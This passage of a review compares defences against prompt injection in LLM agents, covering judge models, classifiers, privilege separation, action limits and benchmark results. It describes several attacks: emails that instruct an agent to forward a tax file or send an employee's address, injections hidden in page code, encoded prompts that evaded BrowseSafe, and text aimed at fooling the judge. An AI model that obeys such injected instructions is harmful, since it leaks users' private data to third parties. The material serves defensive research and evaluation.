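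Four ranks may also be too few for a real mailbox, where messages from an accountant, an employer, a friend and a stranger all arrive through the same tool. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thirteen models on tasks with many levels of trust. The best at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some two-level tests. The benchmark's human checks suggest that at least 80% was attainable. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends training to five levels and treats violations near the top as more severe than those near the bottom.

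### AgentWatcher: a separate judge with written rules

Reasoning about where an instruction came from can happen outside the agent. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge to check an agent's proposed action against a list of written rules. An operator can use this judge with a closed agent, just as they can use a text classifier, but the judge also receives the user's task.

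AgentWatcher first narrows down what the judge has to read. Suppose the agent has read the whole inbox and is about to forward the tax file. A language model with accessible internals, by default Llama-3.1-8B, processes the user's task, the emails and the proposed action. The software then measures how much attention the action's tokens give to each token in the emails. If $A(j)$ is that attention for token $j$, averaged over all heads and layers, the software scores each stretch of ten tokens by

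$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} A(i+k).$$

It takes the stretch with the highest score and keeps 150 tokens before it and 50 after. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, or 630 tokens in total. If the emails are shorter than that, the judge reads all of them.

The judge is a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small general model. It receives the rules, the selected passages, the agent's proposed action and a one-sentence summary of the user's task that keeps the names of any sources. Rules 1 to 10 define what counts as an injection, and rules 11 to 14 list exceptions for agents that use tools. The last column shows how the rules apply to the stranger's email when the user has asked for a summary of unread messages.

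| Rule | What it covers | The stranger's request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct instructions that take control away from the user's task | Applies |
| 2 | Attempts to override system or developer instructions | Applies only if the email attempts this |
| 3 | Requests for secrets or other sensitive information | Applies |
| 4 | Malicious control of tools, or sending data out | Applies |
| 5 | Changes to the output that take control away from the task | Doesn't apply |
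| 6 | Text that explicitly calls attention to particular information | Applies only if the email does this |
| 7 | Requests for extra work beyond the task | Applies |
| 8 | Questions or requests unrelated to the task | Applies |
| 9 | Sending the user to an outside source | Doesn't apply |
| 10 | Posing as a system-level message | Applies only if the email does this |
| 11 | Exception: instructions that lead to an action the task requires | No exception, since a summary doesn't require forwarding |
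| 12 | Exception: harmless instructions that the task requires | No exception, for the same reason |
| 13 | Exception: content from the source that the task names | Unclear |
| 14 | Exception: private data that is merely present (used for one benchmark) | No exception, since the email also asks for a file |

Rule 13 is the difficult one. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, so instructions in that email don't count as injections. In the inbox example, the user has named the unread messages as the source, and the stranger's email is one of them. If rule 13 is read literally, the stranger's instructions don't count as an injection either, although they do under rules 1, 3, 4, 7 and 8. The list doesn't rank the rules, so the judge has to decide which reading makes sense. A sensible judge would conclude that asking for a summary of a message gives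 its sender no authority over the user's files.

If the user has told the agent to do what the accountant's email asks, rules 11 and 13 both allow forwarding the file, because this is now part of the task and the accountant is the named source. But the judge may have only the email's own text as evidence of who sent it, and if the email is long, the selected passages may leave out the sender's name. The judge's reasoning can't be reliable without good information about who is speaking, which language models often misjudge.

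The judge gives its verdict in a fixed format: very brief reasoning, then "No" or "Yes", and after a "Yes", a copy of the injected text. For the stranger's email, the judge should note that the user asked only for a summary, cite rules 4 and 7, and quote the request for the tax file. It should flag an injection even if the agent ignored it. AgentWatcher therefore aims to detect whether an injection is present, although it selects its passages by their influence on the agent.

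Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on 20,000 examples, half of them with injections. They rewarded it for answering "No" on clean examples. On the others, the reward depended on how closely the text it copied matched the injection, so a correct "Yes" with the wrong passage received no reward. Fine-tuning wasn't essential, since on AgentDojo the judge cut the success rate of one type of attack from 22% to 2% without it and to 1% with it.

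When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of AgentDojo tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without it. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, attack success fell from 31% to 2% with no loss of completed tasks. The results held for agents built on seven different models. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that included text aimed at the judge, such as a false definition of prompt injection. In a code-completion test, four such attacks succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 21% to 28% with no defence.

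Each AgentWatcher check takes 8.2 seconds on an A100 processor, roughly ninety times as long as Meta's classifier takes for a full window. Fifty checks would take nearly seven minutes. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest running it only before risky actions. In the inbox example, it would run when the agent tries to forward a file, but not while the agent reads and summarises.

### Simpler judges

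A judge can also work without attention scores or a long list of rules. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompted an off-the-shelf language model to look for an injection in each tool result and copy it out. The software then deletes the matching text and passes on the rest, so the agent can still summarise an email that contained an injection. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of clean tool results in AgentDojo and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. The attack success rate fell from 55% to zero.

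PromptArmor performed much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, where attacks succeeded 14% to 15% of the time, compared with 22% with no defence. The two teams used different agents and implementations, and Wang and colleagues tested a random sample of 200 cases. PromptArmor's performance also depends heavily on the model it uses. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, it missed 16% of contaminated results, so the near-perfect figures apply to a particular model and prompt.

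Another way to make a judge more careful is to give it arguments for both sides. In *CourtGuard* (2025), Wu and Maslowski had one model argue that a text was an injection, another argue that it was harmless, and a third decide. They compared this method with a single judge, testing both on three small models that can run on a local computer. One test used harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, and another used attacks on an email assistant from a public contest.

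| Model | Harmless prompts passed, single judge | Harmless prompts passed, CourtGuard | Email attacks caught, single judge | Email attacks caught, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 58.5% | 73.6% | 95.7% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 90.6% | 94.5% | 59.8% | 14.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 17.4% | 25.6% |

CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms than the single judge with Gemma and Llama, and the same number with Phi. But it caught far fewer attacks with Gemma and Llama, and its F1 score on a third dataset was lower with all three models. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall.

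The debate is a weak test of reasoning about where an instruction came from, because the models received only the text, without being told who sent the email or what the user had asked for. Debate may help a judge weigh the information it has, but it can't supply what is missing. The models were also small, and larger ones might argue better.

### New rules and checkable reasons

An operator can change a reasoning judge's policy by editing a paragraph, whereas changing a classifier's policy usually means collecting examples and retraining. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 couldn't explain the term "prompt injection", so they added a definition to its prompt. The share of injections it missed fell from 60% to 16%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. The operator therefore still has to test an edited prompt on ordinary traffic.

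It is less clear how closely a judge follows the rules it receives. Wang and colleagues replaced their rules with three sets of ten written by GPT-4o-mini, and attack success on AgentDojo stayed at 1% or less with each set. Good rules may be easy to write. But all the sets describe roughly the same thing, so the judge may instead be relying mostly on its own idea of an injection. A harder test would use a rule that departs from the usual idea, such as one allowing a certain supplier to change delivery instructions by email.

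Rules can also go into the agent's prompt. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to extract its secrets. The prompt listed things the assistant must never do based on email content, including revealing credentials and running commands. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The test was informal, and it measured only leaks, so an assistant that refused every emailed request would have done just as well.

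The other advantage, in principle, is that a judge can output a reason for a person to check, while a classifier outputs only a number. The reason can help an operator find a mistake, even though it may not be what caused the verdict. Wu and Maslowski noticed that their single judge sometimes wrote its conclusion first and the argument for it afterwards.

In one of AgentWatcher's false alarms, the user had asked an agent to buy a pencil set. One of the emails was from Alice, who asked for a replacement light bulb and gave her account details to pay for it. The benchmark labels this message harmless, but the judge classified it as an injection because it included login details, requested a payment and departed from the task. The judge also found that rule 13 didn't apply, since Alice was a different person making a separate request. Most of this reasoning is sound, and the agent shouldn't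 buy the bulb without asking the user. But treating Alice as an attacker also stops the agent from buying the pencils. Wang and colleagues say such cases can be inherently difficult to judge without knowing how far to trust the source. An operator who reads the verdict can see that the judge lacked this information, and could supply a list of the user's trusted contacts.

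## The case for relying on neither

A list of trusted contacts would have helped the judge with Alice's light bulb. It wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over Alice's account, and reasoning about the text wouldn't reveal the takeover. Many security specialists therefore think operators should expect some attacks to deceive the agent and build the system so that a deceived agent can't do much harm. On this view, an operator can still run a detector, but the safety of the tax file shouldn't depend on the detector being right.

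OpenAI made this argument in March 2026, using the restructuring email that worked in 50% of tests. Most of that email is ordinary office business, such as finalising job descriptions and checking a budget with the finance team. The request for an employee's name and address is one item on the same list. The email then claims that the assistant is fully authorised to submit those details to a compliance system. A good detector might flag the remarks about the assistant, but little else in the wording is suspicious. The email is an attack because its claims are false, and a company that really had such a system might send something similar.

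A filter in front of the agent therefore has to determine whether the email is true. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context, and reports that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. OpenAI gives no detection rates, so this claim is a judgement from experience.

The argument also applies to a reasoning judge, though less strongly. A judge that has the user's request can check whether the task calls for sending anyone's address. But the task in these tests was broad research into a new employee process, and looking up an employee's profile is arguably part of that.

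OpenAI bases its alternative on how companies treat customer service staff. A company that lets its staff give refunds knows that some customers will lie about missing payments. It gives the staff rules to follow, but it also uses software to cap the refunds, which limits how much it can lose to a lie. David C reaches a similar position from an older security idea, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. David C considers language models inherently confusable and recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has read the stranger's email could then do only what the user would let the stranger do, which doesn't include opening the tax folder.

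### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Source-sink analysis is one way to find the right limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as the stranger's email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending files to outside addresses. The developer looks for paths from sources to sinks and puts a check on each one.

Opening a web page is a less obvious sink. An agent can include private data in the address it requests, and the site's owner can read that data in the server's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check for this. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses that are already public. If the agent requests one of these addresses, the page loads automatically, because the address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise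 the software tells the agent to try another site or asks the user first. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites wouldn't be enough, partly because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an attacker's site. The check doesn't depend on detecting whether a page contains an injection.

Privilege separation goes further by dividing the agent in two. In the basic form, which Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model has the tools but never receives the text. For the inbox summary, the quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary, and the software shows it directly to the user. The stranger's request reaches only a model that can't forward anything. But if the user wants the agent to arrange a meeting by email, the privileged model needs the times the other person suggested.

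Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model pass on certain types of data: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. For the meeting, it returns a list of time slots, and the privileged model compares them with the user's calendar. An email's demand for the user's whole diary can't get through, because a time slot can't express it. The researchers also cap the length of lists, so an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

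They built three agents, each with and without this separation. Attackers tried to make the shopping agent abandon a product, the calendar agent reveal private appointments, and the bug-fixing agent create an unwanted file.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, separated | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
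| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, so the tests mostly confirm that the software works as intended. How much the design limits usefulness depends on how much of the task fits into the permitted types. A product review reduces fairly well to two scores, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. A bug report doesn't reduce so well to a category and some line numbers, because a programmer often needs the report's explanation.

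An attacker can also supply false data of a permitted type. A fake review can't make the shopping agent leave the page, but it can still lead the agent to give a bad product a score of ten. Jacob and colleagues treat this as misinformation rather than prompt injection and don't claim to prevent it.

### Nine configurations against a persistent attacker

Attackers who revise their attempts have beaten many published detectors, and advocates of hard limits want to know whether ordinary code holds up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations using more than 20,000 attacks. The researchers gave an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro a system message containing three secrets, such as an access token. A second copy of Gemini played a user trying to extract them. It wrote ten attacks per round, kept the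 five that scored best, and used them and the assistant's responses to write the next ten.

Each secret in a response added 0.30 to the attack's score, while the assistant's name or a copied phrase added 0.10 or less. The table shows the round in which an attack first scored 0.90 or more, which the researchers treated as a critical leak. For the configuration with no defence, it shows the round in which the score reached 1.

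| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No defence | Round 9 |
| Phrase filter and a Gemini judge on incoming text | Round 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | Round 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Labels giving the system message priority | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | Round 277 |
| All defences except the check on outgoing text | No critical leak in 500 rounds |
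| Check on outgoing text alone | No leak in 500 rounds |
| All defences, including the outgoing check | No leak in 500 rounds |

The outgoing check is ordinary code that blocks a response if it contains text from the system message. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations with this check three times each and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the count for each configuration. They conclude that application code has to enforce security, because a model under attack can't reliably protect itself.

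The result for the combined defences complicates this conclusion. Without the outgoing check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. Leaking one whole secret would have scored 0.30, so none of the three came out in full. Each defence that relied on the model broke when used alone, but the combination seems to have protected the secrets fairly well. The test also provides little evidence about the trained instruction hierarchies of Wallace and colleagues or Guo and colleagues, because its priority labels were only text in the prompt.

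The outgoing check's perfect score is partly due to how the researchers measured leaks. The check and the scoring program both look for exact text, so a secret that the assistant encoded or spelled out letter by letter could pass the check and not be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. They also saw attacks that inferred information from changes in the assistant's refusals, without the assistant printing the secret. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

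The result probably generalises to passwords and access keys, which are fixed strings that should never appear in a response. It generalises much less well to the tax file. The user may want the file to go to the accountant, and a check for matching text can't determine whether a recipient is legitimate. An agent could also reveal the user's income in a sentence that doesn't appear in the file. The resignation letter that OpenAI's attacker got an agent to send needn't have contained any secret.

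Tests of limits on actions are closer to the inbox case, and their results are mixed. Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it with a small agent on part of AgentDojo. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Because Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, the researchers also wrote an attack meant to make that model permit the harmful action. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, although they suspect that disguising the request also made the agent less likely to carry it out.

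*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, found no clear benefit from Progent or from a control modelled on CaMeL, a design that plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone. In nine of ten comparisons, the uncertainty range for attack success overlapped with that of the undefended agent. The only added defence with a measurable benefit was a model trained to resist injections. The benchmark used its own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL for agents that run shell commands, so other versions might do better, but even perfect enforcement doesn't help much if the rules permit the attack.

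### What the limits cost and what they miss

Hard limits also block useful work. In the AgentDojo test, Progent cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. In *INFUSE*, it cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. CaMeL's reported loss is smaller, with 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed compared with 84% without it. But *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions partway through, so the benchmark may understate how much useful work fixed plans block. In some tasks, such as carrying out the accountant's request, the right action depends on outside content. A survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), concludes that most defences can't support tasks of this kind.

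The same trade-off appears in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode. OpenAI says most users don't need it. A user who wants an agent to deal with email would give up much of what makes the agent useful.

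An injection can cause harm without making the agent take a forbidden action. Xiang and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop. A rule lets the agent pay only recipients the user has named, and Joe qualifies. The agent looks up the price on a web page, where an injection gives an inflated figure, so it overpays Joe without breaking the rule. The same rule would block a legitimate request to pay a bill whose recipient appears only in an email. Limits on actions also can't prevent the wrong total in the invoice summary, since the only output is text. OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, likewise warns that an injection in an uploaded file could still cause an incorrect answer.

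Asking the user to confirm risky actions would keep the agent more useful, but people stop reading the requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also paid for a study in which 1,053 testers each worked through a coding session with one request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

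The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But the size of the gap is hard to dismiss. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests people pay more attention to occasional questions about something substantial.

### The role that remains for detection

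OpenAI itself relies heavily on the model's judgement. Most attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to make the assistant send private information to a third party, and most of those it knows of fail because the trained model refuses. The true proportion of refusals may be lower, because this count leaves out attacks that succeeded without anyone noticing. OpenAI's check on outgoing information is for attacks that do convince the model. Its position is still compatible with putting a lot of effort into training the agent to recognise attacks.

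Detectors can also be useful without making the final decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans tool results and adds a warning to suspicious ones, reminding the agent to focus on what the user asked for. A separate language model checks risky actions before they happen. It first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

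This second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but none of the tool results. The stranger therefore can't address it directly through the email, and it can recognize without the email that forwarding a tax file has nothing to do with a summary. Xiang and colleagues recommend this general approach because they think some security decisions require a model that can interpret context, but that the model shouldn't read raw text from an attacker. The restriction is a drawback in the accountant's case, because the model can check that the user agreed to do whatever the accountant asked, but not whether the accountant asked for the file.

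Hard limits can also help with detection. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. If the software stops an agent from forwarding the tax file during a routine summary, the operator has a good reason to search the inbox for the email that prompted the attempt.

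## Which detects more when both read the same text?

A detector can help even when hard limits protect the tax file, so an operator still has to choose between a classifier and a reasoning judge. The obvious way to compare them is to give both the same text and count what each flags. Three published tests do roughly this, using web pages, messages to government chatbots, and attacks from the Tensor Trust game. In all three, the detector works mainly from the text and has no reliable record of who wrote it. The judge therefore can't rely on knowing where an instruction came from, which its supporters claim is its main advantage.

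### Web pages full of harmless clutter

Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, built BrowseSafe-Bench to resemble the pages its agent reads. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) took text from real websites, removed personal details and wrapped it in newly generated page code. To nearly every page they added harmless elements that look like hiding places for an attack, such as code comments and hidden form fields. They then put an injection into about half of the pages. The benchmark has 14,719 pages, including 3,680 for testing.

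The table shows some of the results. The false positive rates are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that a detector does not flag.

| Detector | Reasoning | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | None | 36.0% | 22.1% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Minimal | 75.0% | 76.7% | 28% |
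| GPT-5 Mini | Low | 85.4% | 77.6% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 84.9% | 81.9% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 85.5% | 79.2% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 81.0% | 86.6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Medium | 80.5% | 86.8% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 80.7% | 85.5% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Medium | 86.3% | 80.5% | 6% |
| BrowseSafe, fine-tuned on the benchmark | None | 90.4% | 84.1% | 2% |

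Reasoning helped Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, mostly by reducing false alarms. Sonnet caught slightly fewer injections when it reasoned, but its false positive rate fell from 26% to 6%. Most operators would accept that trade because harmless pages far outnumber attacks. GPT-5 Mini did no better at medium or high reasoning settings than at low, and Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from reasoning at any setting.

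Sonnet's score also depends on how Zhang and colleagues treated refusals. With medium reasoning, Sonnet refused to classify 650 of the 3,680 pages, and they counted every refusal as a flag. Sonnet flagged about 110 harmless pages, so at least 540 of the refusals must have been on pages with injections. That is more than a third of the injections it was credited with catching. An operator can block any page that a judge refuses to discuss, but a refusal doesn't come with a reason the operator can check.

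Prompt Guard 2 almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed 78% of the injections. Some of the misses were predictable, because the model has a 512-token window and the benchmark's pages run to as many as 80,000 tokens. Meta also defines an attack narrowly, and many of the injections are polite requests to send data somewhere.

### Which attacks the detectors missed

Zhang and colleagues also broke the results down by the type of attack and where it appeared on the page. The next table gives balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 50%.

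| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | BrowseSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 63% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| False authority or urgency | 51% | 81% | 90% | 92% |
| Request posed as a hypothetical question | 51% | 79% | 86% | 92% |
| Instruction in another language | 66% | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| Any type, in a code comment | 77% | 86% | 97% | 99% |
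| Any type, in a visible paragraph | 50% | 76% | 82% | 86% |

Prompt Guard 2 detected some attacks hidden in the page's code but none of those written into visible paragraphs, which made up more than half of the total. Visible attacks were also harder for the other detectors. Attacks in other languages were the hardest to detect on average across more than twenty models and settings. Average balanced accuracy was 85% for explicit commands and 75% for attacks that a reader could mistake for ordinary page content.

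Adding harmless elements that resemble attacks also lowered accuracy. Average balanced accuracy was about 90% on pages with none of these elements and about 81% on pages with three, and it stayed near 81% on pages with up to twelve. The first figure comes from only 44 pages, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the direction is plausible. When Zhang and colleagues first trained detectors without these elements, the detectors memorised common attack vocabulary and did badly on realistic pages.

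### Training on the same kind of page

BrowseSafe, the detector with the best score, is a classifier in that it judges a page without reasoning. According to its model card, Perplexity's *BrowseSafe*, it is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general language model, and outputs only "yes" or "no". It has about 350 times as many parameters as Prompt Guard 2, but uses only about a tenth of them for each token.

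BrowseSafe also trained on 11,039 pages from the same benchmark. The test pages were new to it, but the same process had generated them, using the same page templates, types of attack and kinds of harmless clutter. Its competitors had only a written description of the task and some examples. BrowseSafe's four-point lead over Sonnet therefore shows what an operator can gain by training on its own kind of data, but is weak evidence about whether classifiers are better than judges. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the models they tested would match or beat BrowseSafe after the same training.

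They also retrained the detector with parts of the data left out. Its F1 score was 93.5% on websites it had never seen, so it hadn't just memorised sites. On types of attack missing from its training, it scored 86.3%, about the same as Sonnet. On injections in unfamiliar parts of the page, it scored 78.8%, lower than most of the general models scored on the full test. Underhill (2026) reports in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that researchers at the security company Lasso later got about 36% of their malicious prompts past BrowseSafe using encodings and similar disguises.

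*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from Perplexity, provides stronger evidence for specialised training. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most pairs are built around injections that Perplexity's agent had encountered on live websites. The researchers trained models on 29,500 of the pairs, including a text detector with only 0.8 billion parameters.

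The training program scores both pages in each pair. If $f(x^+)$ is the detector's raw score for the page with the injection and $f(x^-)$ is its score for the clean copy, the program minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ell(f(x^+), 1) + \ell(f(x^-), 0)\right] + \lambda \ln\left(1 + e^{\,m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)}\right).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss $\ell$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the detector unless the injected page scores higher than its clean copy by at least a margin $m$. The two pages share a topic, a layout and all their harmless instructions, so the detector can lower this term only by responding to the injection.

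This detector reached an F1 score of 98.3% on page code, with a 1.4% false positive rate. The best general model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 91.6% and flagged 14.3% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.0% of them but missed more attacks, and its F1 score was 86.5%. The small detector's lead shrank on a simplified Markdown version of each page, where its F1 score was 93.3% and its false positive rate was 7.4%.

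This detector was also trained and tested on data from a single collection, so the comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one. The labels may have favoured the general models, because Chen and colleagues kept a page from the live web only if at least four of six votes by three such models identified an injection. GPT-5.5 was one of the three, yet it flagged 21% of the clean pages.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models follow the injections they can detect. They had fifteen general models classify each page and, in a separate run, carry out a user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the classification run. This fits the gap that Dong and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B and suggests that a separate check can help even if the same model does both the check and the task.

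### Seconds and cents per page

Detectors that don't write out reasoning are faster. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, BrowseSafe took less than a second per page, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini took around two seconds, and Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds. Prompt Guard 2 took 0.19 seconds without a graphics processor. Checking 50 emails one after another would take about ten seconds with Prompt Guard 2 and between 19 and 30 minutes with Sonnet 4.5. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their small detector at $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for frontier models.

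Perplexity hides some of the delay by scanning a page while the agent plans its next step. Zhang and colleagues also propose sending uncertain cases, whose scores fall near the threshold, to a slower reasoning model. Their trained detector struggled with some unfamiliar variations that the large general models handled better. The security team could also use the second model's verdicts to spot new kinds of attack and add them to the training data. If the second model clears an uncertain page, the system could still check the agent's later actions more strictly. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much any of this would help.

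### A judge that reasons in fixed steps

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, uses a general model as a judge to protect its public chatbots. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, GovTech engineers Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested the judge on 770 harmless prompts and 159 attacks. They picked the harmless prompts by hand from real chatbot traffic and included some that look like attacks. In one of these, a user tells the chatbot to ignore all previous prompts except the first, then asks about claiming a taxi fare. An automated attacker based on GPT-4o wrote the attacks, revising each one against the chatbots.

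In this table, the false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Time per prompt | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.04 s | 16% | 40% | 5% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0.04 s | 40% | 32% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.53 s | 74% | 89% | 2% |
| Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 s | 87% | 82% | 4% |
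| Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | 2.02 s | 92% | 80% | 5% |
| Judge: GPT-5.1 | 4.04 s | 79% | 98% | 0.4% |

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open OpenAI model that classifies text according to a policy the operator writes. The judges mostly beat it on recall, and even the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught more than five times as many attacks as Prompt Guard 2 while raising slightly fewer false alarms. GovTech considers a second and a half fast enough for live chatbots.

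Le and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning and instead made each judge fill in a fixed form. The judge first sets aside any framing, such as a claim that the request is for a novel or a research paper, to find what the user is really asking for. It then puts the request into one of five categories:

- an ordinary work instruction, such as a request for a chart;
- a general factual overview;
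- safety knowledge, such as how to recognise a phishing email;
- detailed methods of causing harm;
- an attempt to bypass the chatbot's rules.

For a request on a harmful topic, the judge looks for words that indicate a protective purpose, such as "identify" or "mitigate". It rates the possible harm and drafts a verdict, then has to argue against that draft. If the draft flags the prompt, the judge checks whether the prompt could be a normal instruction in assertive language. If the draft passes the prompt, the judge checks whether the user is asking for harmful methods without a protective purpose. It then gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence, which the software converts to one of six scores, from 0 for a confident "safe" to 1 for a confident "attack".

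Le and colleagues compared their form with the jailbreak check in OpenAI's Guardrails library, in which a model gives its verdict directly. The form had a higher F1 score with every model they tried. This is some evidence for reasoning in steps, but the two prompts also give the judge different information about attacks. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning as well lowered the form's F1 score for every model tested. Le and colleagues suggest that when the instructions are already explicit, further reasoning only complicates the task.

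They also tried combining judges by taking a weighted average of their scores and flagging a prompt when the average exceeded a threshold. GPT-5.1, the best single judge, had an F1 score of 88.0%. Adding GPT-5 Mini raised this to 89.6%, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to those two raised it to 90.1%. Most combinations didn't help. Only four of the ten pairs beat the better of their two members, and every group of four did worse than the best group of three within it. The test had 159 attacks, so a gain of one or two points represents only a few prompts, and three judges cost more to run than one.

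The results are hard to apply to the stranger's email. Most of the examples Le and colleagues give are direct prompts from the chatbot's own user, so they contain no instructions from a third party who lacks authority. The judge's prompt defines an attack largely as an attempt to obtain harmful content. One of the listed attacks asks how a community can organise a movement in response to government policies. That prompt is benign under Meta's definition, so some of Prompt Guard 2's misses result from a difference in what counts as an attack. The judge had detailed instructions that matched the policy behind the test.

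### When reasoning runs out of room

The third test includes decision models, a new kind of detector similar to a classifier. A decision model takes a text and a written question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) compared seven decision models with two general models, Gemma4-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. The test used 150 attacks from Tensor Trust and 150 harmless queries, half of which contained suspicious terms such as "password".

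The general models answered in three ways. In the first, the model gave a one-token answer, and the software read the probability of each option directly from the model's output. In the other two, the model wrote a probability itself, either immediately or after reasoning.

| Detector | Time per query | Recall, default threshold | Recall, 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B, one token | 0.08 s | 67% | 97% | 0.996 |
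| Gemma4-8B, written probability | 6.7 s | 65% | 65% | 0.965 |
| Gemma4-8B, reasoning | 51.9 s | 83% | 87% | 0.973 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, one token | 0.11 s | 52% | 95% | 0.984 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 28.6 s | 55% | 55% | 0.984 |
| Tev1-4B (decision model) | 0.13 s | 73% | 96% | 0.997 |
| Clef-Flash-9B (decision model) | 0.06 s | 82% | 99% | 0.997 |
| Clef-27B (decision model) | 0.82 s | 96% | 99% | 0.998 |

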